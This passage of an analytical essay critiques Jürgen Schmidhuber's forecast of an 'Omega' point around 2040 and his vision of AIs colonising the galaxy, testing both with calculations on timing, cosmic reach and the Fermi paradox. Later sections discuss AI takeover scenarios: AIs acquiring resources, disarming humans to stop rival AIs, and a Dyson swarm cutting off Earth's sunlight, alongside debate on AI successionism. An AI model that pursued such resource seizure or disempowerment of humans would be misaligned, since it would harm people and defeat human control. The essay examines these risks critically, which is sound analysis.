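The December 2025 revision of *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (Schmidhuber, 2022) keeps Omega at "2040 or so" but moves the last step before it from "more or less the year 2030" to "more or less the year 2029". Neither year fits exactly, since 13 years before 2040 is 2027. Citing his keynote at the 2025 Mobile World Congress, Schmidhuber also adds a shorter summary that divides by about 1,000 at each step. In this summary, the Big Bang was 13 billion years ago, the first hominids appeared 13 million years ago, civilisation began 13 thousand years ago, and another revolutionary period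 of only 13 years may begin "within the next few years".

He says "many predict" that cheap AIs will have the power of a human brain at that last step. By his five-year rule, the hardware for this would arrive in 2021 if a brain needs 10¹⁶ operations per second, or in 2041 if it needs 10²⁰, his upper limit. The forecast of about 2030 is near the middle of that range, but the range is wide and raw computing power doesn't guarantee human ability.

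### How much of the list points to 2040?

Two simple calculations, neither of them Schmidhuber's, show how weakly the list supports the date.

If Omega came in 2100 instead, every event would be 60 years further from it. The distance to the 13th-century guns would grow from 823 to 883 years, or 7 percent, which is within Schmidhuber's 10 percent error. The distance to agriculture would grow by less than half a percent, and the distance to anything older by even less. But the distance to the industrial revolution would grow by 29 percent, and the distance to 1989 would more than double. The 12 steps from the origin of life to the guns therefore fit 2100 about as well as 2040. Only the last three steps help distinguish the two dates, and one of those is still in the future.

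There are many candidates for the two remaining events. In the pattern of quarters, the last completed step falls 51 years before Omega, so Omega's date depends on which recent event is treated as decisive. Choosing 1989 gives 2040, while the first commercial microprocessor, in 1971, would have given 2022, and ChatGPT would give 2073. For the step before, James Watt's steam-engine patent of 1769 would have put Omega in 1975. The date 2040 comes mostly from the decision to treat the years around 1990 as a turning point, as it did in the 2003 list.

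The second calculation estimates how easily an event could land near a quarter by luck. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, an error of 10 percent either way covers this share of the interval between one quarter and the next:

ln(1.1 / 0.9) / ln 4 = 0.201 / 1.386 ≈ 0.145

If there are ten candidate events in each interval, scattered evenly and independently on that scale, the chance that at least one falls close enough is:

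1 − (1 − 0.145)¹⁰ ≈ 0.79

At 79 percent for each step, luck alone would produce about 11 of the 14 steps between the Big Bang and 2027. With 20 candidates, the chance rises to 96 percent, and a complete set of 14 becomes slightly more likely than not. Ten candidates is a modest number, since between his dates for the first animals and the first mammals, Schmidhuber could have chosen the Cambrian explosion, the first land plants, the first forests, the first vertebrates on land or the largest known mass extinction.

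The calculation assumes that the candidates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the last few centuries contain as many great events as whole geological ages. Luck can explain why events fall near the quarters, but not why they become more frequent towards the present.

### The memory objection

In 2006, Schmidhuber himself proposed an explanation for the crowding. People may give equal amounts of memory to periods that get exponentially longer the further back they are. The time between two and four lifetimes ago would then take up about as much room in history books as the time between four and eight lifetimes ago. Each period would contribute a similar number of "important" events, so history would always seem to speed up as it approached the writer's own time.

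Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525. Printing had come to Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began 24 years after that. If the gaps keep halving, the remaining ones add up to 24 years and history converges around 1540. The example also shows that small changes to the dates are enough to produce such a pattern, since historians usually date Gutenberg's press to about 1450 and the Reformation to 1517.

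He also admits to a personal motive. He was born in 1963, would very much like to witness Omega, and does not expect to live long past 2040. He writes that this may lead him to find patterns that suit his wishes and ignore others. In 2003 he had already called his extrapolation "very naive and speculative" and "driven by wishful thinking". He is less candid in the later histories, where he tells readers to take the prediction "with a grain of salt" and refers them to the older work, but leaves out both the objection and the motive.

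The objection is strongest for human history, where the events come from books. It is weaker for earlier events such as the first mammals, because geologists date fossils from rocks, not human records. But the choice of fossils can still create an apparent acceleration. Mammals include primates, and primates include hominids, so each group on the list has to be younger than the one before. Tracing a sparrow's ancestry through dinosaurs, birds and songbirds would also produce a series of ever more recent events.

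### Kelly, Modis and Korotayev

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, makes a similar objection to Kurzweil's charts in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006). Kurzweil plots the time between milestones against the time before the present, with logarithmic scales on both axes. Kelly argues that such a chart will always seem to show a singularity at the moment someone draws it. Schmidhuber counts back from 2040 rather than from the present, so the criticism doesn't apply to him exactly, but the difference matters only for his few most recent steps.

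Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, compiled many of the milestones that Kurzweil used. He thinks they follow an S-curve, which rises faster and faster at first, then levels off as it approaches a limit. The early part of an S-curve looks much like exponential growth, so past events alone can hardly show which one the milestones follow. Modis later pointed out that two decades had passed without a milestone comparable to the internet or nuclear energy, although the exponential trend implied several. He wrote this before ChatGPT was released, and the AI advances of 2026 are a strong candidate for such a milestone.

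Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run history with mathematical models, takes the acceleration more seriously. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), he analysed Kurzweil's list and another that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled independently. Both closely fit a simple formula:

rate of milestones = C / (t* − t)

Here t is the date, C is a constant and t* is the singular point, where the rate becomes infinite. In the best fit, t* is about 2029 for Kurzweil's list and 2027 for Panov's. Schmidhuber's quarters follow the same formula, because steps that shrink by a constant ratio occur at a rate inversely proportional to the time left until t*.

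Korotayev thinks the singular point probably marks the time when development stops accelerating and begins a long slowdown. He does not expect the rate to become infinite. Schmidhuber's pattern has to break somewhere, because no society could go through revolutions as quickly as it eventually requires. After 2027, the next steps would come in late 2036 and early 2039, then about ten weeks before Omega, then 18 days before it.

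The starting point of Schmidhuber's list is also doubtful. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) finds that development in the universe as a whole slowed over the first few billion years after the Big Bang, while development on Earth has accelerated for about 4 billion years, since life began. Schmidhuber puts the Big Bang and life on a single accelerating curve, which leaves out rapid early changes such as the formation of the first atoms and stars.

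Korotayev's two lists may share the same bias, since Kurzweil and Panov drew on similar histories. World population is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of important events. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed in Science that a nearly identical formula described population growth over the previous two thousand years. The formula gave an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026, when the actual population was about 8.3 billion. Growth sped up for centuries, but the rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 percent a year and has since fallen below 1 percent as families have become smaller.

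## Would AIs spread through space, and what would become of humans?

In the Scientific American essay, Schmidhuber predicts that AIs will transform the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. He argues that AIs that invent their own goals will need energy and matter to pursue them, and that space has far more of both than Earth's biosphere, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. Well-designed robots can tolerate space, which is deadly for people, so factories that copy themselves can spread outwards from the asteroid belt. Once a distant station has a receiver, more AIs can travel there as data sent by radio.

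### Energy and matter

The sunlight figure is right. Earth catches a disc of light with its own radius, 6,371 km, while the sun's light spreads over a sphere with a radius of about 149.6 million km:

π × 6,371² / (4π × 149,600,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is one part in 2.2 billion.

The argument is weaker for matter. The asteroids in the belt together have only about a 2,500th of Earth's mass, though a factory can lift material off them with little energy because they are small. A January 2025 blog post, *on eating the sun*, points out that the sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. An AI looking for matter has no obvious reason to spare Earth, even if it has good reason to go elsewhere for energy.

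The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources, because more energy and computing power help with whatever it is trying to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the point in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Schmidhuber adds an argument from selection in *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks*: AIs that don't go where the resources are "won't have an impact". Even if only one AI in a thousand expands and makes copies that do the same, its descendants will eventually hold nearly everything outside Earth.

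### Crossing the galaxy

The disc of the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, and its farthest stars are some 76,000 light-years from Earth. Reaching those stars in 300,000 years would require an average speed of a quarter of the speed of light, and crossing the whole disc in that time would require a third. Voyager 1, which is leaving the solar system at 17 km per second, would take more than a billion years to travel either distance.

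Accelerating one kilogram to a quarter of light speed takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ joules, the energy of a 700-kiloton nuclear bomb. The sun gives off more than 100 billion times as much every second, so energy would not limit AIs that could collect a good share of it.

The average speed has to include stops. If AIs travel at half the speed of light in hops of 10 light-years and spend 500 years at each stop building new probes, each hop takes 520 years, and 7,600 hops take about 4 million years. The 500 years is the replication time in a cautious 1980 design by Robert Freitas. With hops of 1,000 light-years, the journey takes 76 hops of 2,500 years each, or 190,000 years. Schmidhuber's timetable therefore requires AIs either to make long hops or to build probes much faster.

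Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, chose long hops for a bigger project, a launch to every galaxy within reach. In their plan, robots take Mercury apart and turn half of it into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and collectors around the sun. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels. Each new collector supplies power for more mining, so the whole planet is gone in 31 years. The swarm then powers launchers that fire probes directly at distant galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator and a rocket for slowing down:

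| Launch speed | Rocket for stopping | Probe's mass | Galaxies in reach | Solar output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The physics is sound, but the plan depends on a great deal of engineering. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does and automate any task. They defend the 30-gram replicator by comparing it to an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. But an acorn grows in soil, under an atmosphere, and nobody has built a machine that does anything similar on an asteroid. If the replicator weighed 500 tonnes, like Freitas's, the launches would use the sun's entire output for 900 to 11,000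 years. Armstrong and Sandberg also cite a much slower estimate of 50 million to a billion years to fill the galaxy alone.

Schmidhuber acknowledges in Jazzyear's *The Father of Generative AI Without Turing Award* (2024) that the necessary technology doesn't exist yet. No 3D printer can make a complete copy of itself, he says, because it depends on other machines to mine and refine its materials and on people to manage and repair everything. He expects societies of machines to do all this eventually, and thinks commercial pressure will bring them about because their owners would become very rich. A few hundred thousand years is thus physically possible but near the optimistic end, and that period would begin only once such machines exist.

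### How much of the universe is within reach?

Schmidhuber then overestimates how far AIs could spread. He writes in the essay that the universe will last so long that "there will probably be enough time to reach all of it". His later history has AIs spreading through the "entire visible cosmos", and he told Jazzyear much the same in 2024. In his TEDx talk *True Artificial Intelligence will change everything*, he corrected himself from "all of it" to "all of the visible parts", which is still far too much.

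The obstacle is that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. According to Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, the distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. At that rate, a gap of 17.3 billion light-years grows by one light-year each year:

17.3 billion × ln 2 / 12 billion ≈ 1

A radio signal crossing that gap covers one light-year a year and gets no closer to the other side. The expansion has not quite settled at its final rate, so today's limit is slightly lower, at 16.5 billion light-years. Astronomers can observe matter that is now up to 46.4 billion light-years away, because its light set out when it was much closer. The reachable share of the observable volume is:

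(16.5 / 46.4)³ ≈ 0.045

About 20 billion out of 400 billion galaxies are reachable. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already too far away to reach. The reachable region keeps shrinking, so more time doesn't help.

Even the 4.5 percent figure assumes travel at the speed of light. AIs that sustain only a fraction of that speed could cover the same fraction of the distance, and the cube of that fraction of the volume. At a quarter to a third of light speed, the speed required for the galactic timetable, they could reach roughly 300 to 700 million galaxies. Travel by radio doesn't change this much, since a physical machine has to arrive first and build the receiver.

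Schmidhuber also predicts that intelligence will spread throughout the visible cosmos by the time the universe is 55 billion years old, about 41 billion years from now. By Ord's figures, AIs moving at almost the speed of light would have reached between half and nine-tenths of the reachable galaxies by then, or 2 to 4 percent of the visible ones.

These limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Results from the DESI galaxy survey in 2024 and 2025 hinted that it may be weakening. Ord explains that the limit would disappear if the acceleration stopped, but a milder acceleration would still leave only a finite number of galaxies within reach.

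### The empty sky

If machines can spread this easily, some from an older civilisation should have reached us already. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from more than 2.5 million galaxies. Astronomers have found no trace of any. Schmidhuber's essay does not mention this puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox.

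*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that no civilisation can keep up exponential growth. Schmidhuber accepts a version of this limit in his 2022 history, where he expects the growth of computing power to slow within a few centuries, because the matter available to machines spreading outward at a fixed speed grows only as the cube of time. But cubic growth would still fill a galaxy, so the limit explains why we see no sign of other civilisations only if they stop expanding early.

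*Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) finds that civilisations lasting between about 5,000 and 100,000 years could exist in the Milky Way without detecting one another. Schmidhuber's AIs would have to last longer than that to spread through the whole galaxy. If his forecast is right, the likeliest reason we haven't detected any other civilisations is that technological life is extremely rare and Earth's is the first within range. That is possible, but the lack of detections still counts somewhat against his forecast.

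### Many AIs or one?

Schmidhuber imagines many AIs, each with its own utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much the AI prefers them). These functions evolve quickly, and the AIs compete and cooperate much as species do in an ecosystem.

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI would come to dominate, in exchanges later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought that one AI could improve itself so fast that it would leave all others behind. Hanson expected many developers to advance together, because they copy and buy from one another. So far, events look closer to what Hanson expected. For example, Moonshot says its freely downloadable Kimi K3 comes close to Anthropic's Fable. But METR has found evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, so one developer could still pull ahead.

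Distance favours Schmidhuber's view in the long run. A message across the galaxy and its reply take up to 200,000 years, so no central mind could manage the whole galaxy, and even copies of a single AI would have time to diverge. But a signal can cross the Earth in a fraction of a second, so if one AI can ever dominate, it will do so there, before the expansion into space begins.

Having a variety of AIs doesn't by itself make people safer. If 100 independent AIs each had a 99 percent chance of leaving Earth alone, the chance that all of them would do so is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If any of them didn't, people would need some of the other AIs to defend them, and competition gives those AIs a reason to spend their resources elsewhere.

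### Uploaded minds

A mind upload is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, based on a detailed scan. Schmidhuber considers it physically plausible. Storage would not be a problem, since Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that 100 terabytes could hold the connections of one brain. Scanning is much harder. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but a human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many.

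Schmidhuber argues that even successful uploads would eventually have to change so much to keep up with AIs that little of the original person would remain. A simulated brain keeps the memory limits, drives and habits that evolution gave it, while AIs can redesign themselves from scratch. This is persuasive as long as uploads have to compete. But if they had secure rights to some energy and computing power, they could stay as they were, just as people today can live well without being the best at anything.

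Armstrong and Sandberg remark that a ship with human couples and an onboard factory would count as a self-replicating probe, though a very impractical one. Small robots could also carry uploads, or the genetic data to grow people at the destination. Robots would go first because space is hostile to humans, but whether people ever follow depends on the robots' goals or on who controls them.

### Would the AIs leave people alone?

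The essay gives only one reason why any AI would stay interested in Earth. Schmidhuber thinks some AIs will be fascinated by living things until they fully understand how life works. That limit follows from his theory of artificial curiosity, in which the reward shrinks as predictions stop improving. Eight billion people might keep an AI learning for a long time. But an AI could be curious about people and still harm them, just as biologists who are fascinated by mice kill millions of them in experiments.

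Schmidhuber's 2017 interviews differ on how interested AIs would be in humans. The Hindu's is headlined *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, but in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that beings are mostly interested in others like themselves, so superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in one another. He adds that people don't set out to kill all ants just because they are smarter, and that the world's ants still weigh about as much as its humans. A 2022 estimate puts the ants' total weight at only about a fifth of the humans', but ants are certainly not dying out.

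The comparison is less comforting than he intends. Builders have no interest in ants, but they destroy nests whenever they want the land. Ants survive because they are tiny, live almost everywhere and need very little. Humans use a large part of the planet's surface, and they could build rival AIs, which gives an existing AI a reason to disarm them. Great apes are a closer comparison, since they are large and need a lot of space, and people have driven most ape species close to extinction, mainly by hunting them and clearing their forests.

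Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the solar system's size would not protect Earth. A Dyson swarm that left a gap for Earth would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sunlight it could collect. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, but Arnault's wealth does not mean he will give a stranger $77. Trade doesn't solve the problem either. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but the stronger one may gain more by taking the weaker one's land or sunlight.

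AIs could endanger humans without being hostile. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would circle the Sun well inside Earth's orbit and could be complete within a few decades. Unless the swarm left a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, the planet would lose the visible light that plants need, though it might still receive waste heat from the collectors.

Yudkowsky acknowledges a limit to his argument, which is that Arnault could easily spend $77 if he wanted to. When sparing Earth would take so little of the AIs' resources, even a very slight concern for people might be enough. Keeping eight billion human bodies running takes only about 800 gigawatts, roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Human safety then depends on whether AIs have that slight concern, not on the size of space. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger here, because Schmidhuber's case for safety relies on AIs being busy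 elsewhere.

Schmidhuber told The Hindu that AIs can learn ethics as children do, from experience and correction, and gave the example of punishing a child who burns ants with a lens. When Jazzyear asked in 2024 whether AI leaves any room for trial and error, he replied that the same reasoning would forbid having babies, since any baby might become a killer. He said a friendly and responsible education makes a good outcome much more likely for both children and AIs.

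The analogy between AIs and children leaves out important differences. Children inherit a brain that evolved for living among other people, and a badly brought-up child is only one person, whom others can restrain, while a badly trained AI could make millions of copies of itself. Schmidhuber also says that AI poses no new existential threat at present and that hydrogen bombs deserve more fear. This may have been true in 2024, but it doesn't cover the far more capable AIs he predicts.

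Others disagree about the size of the risk. In *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), Hinton puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 1 percent. In 2024 he had spoken of 10 to 20 percent within 30 years, so such figures are rough. Even 1 percent amounts to an expected loss of 83 million lives. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton has joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. The machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan rejects the whole discussion. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and says such talk does real harm when it dominates public debate.

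### "But that's OK"

Schmidhuber predicts that humans "won't play a significant role" in spreading intelligence, and adds, "But that's OK." Someone can accept the prediction without the judgement, or the judgement without the prediction. The prediction is compatible with people dying out, and also with people living comfortably on Earth while machines settle the galaxy. Many who would accept the second outcome would be appalled by the first.

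Schmidhuber justifies this judgement by saying that civilisation is one step, but not the last, on the universe's path "towards higher complexity". But a trend isn't necessarily good. Complexity is also a doubtful measure of value, since a galaxy full of factories could be extremely complex and contain nobody who enjoys anything.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, defends a similar position. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, he argued that succession is inevitable because humanity has no single authority that could decide otherwise, researchers will work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He thinks people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and take pride in them. The roboticist Hans Moravec had called such machines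 "mind children" in 1988.

Sutton's four steps support the forecast but not the judgement. Patel objected that some great changes are bad and that people should at least try to give AIs good values, as parents do with their children. Hanson offers a better argument for accepting successors. Every generation gives way to descendants whose values would have shocked it, and people don't usually call that a catastrophe. However, those ancestors could count on their human descendants to feel love, pain and boredom, whereas nobody knows whether AIs feel anything.

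Daniel Faggella, who organised a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in 2025, takes a position in between. He would welcome only a "worthy successor", one with enough moral value that people would gladly let it determine the future, and one of his requirements is that it be conscious. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that the idea of AI replacing humanity attracts people because it relieves a painful conflict, letting them see that outcome as heroic or inevitable instead of as a disaster. His argument gives AI researchers a reason to distrust their own comfort with the idea, though it doesn't refute Schmidhuber or Sutton.

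Even the sharpest critics of building superintelligence accept a future that humans share with AIs. In a footnote to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that life from Earth, including superhuman AIs, should eventually "fill the stars with fun and wonder", but that humanity should not kill itself by trying to do it next year. The footnote is quoted in Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a review that favours building superintelligence.

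Ord's figures support waiting, even for someone who cares only about the cosmic outcome. Each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of range. A ten-year delay would therefore be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good outcome by more than one in 500 million.
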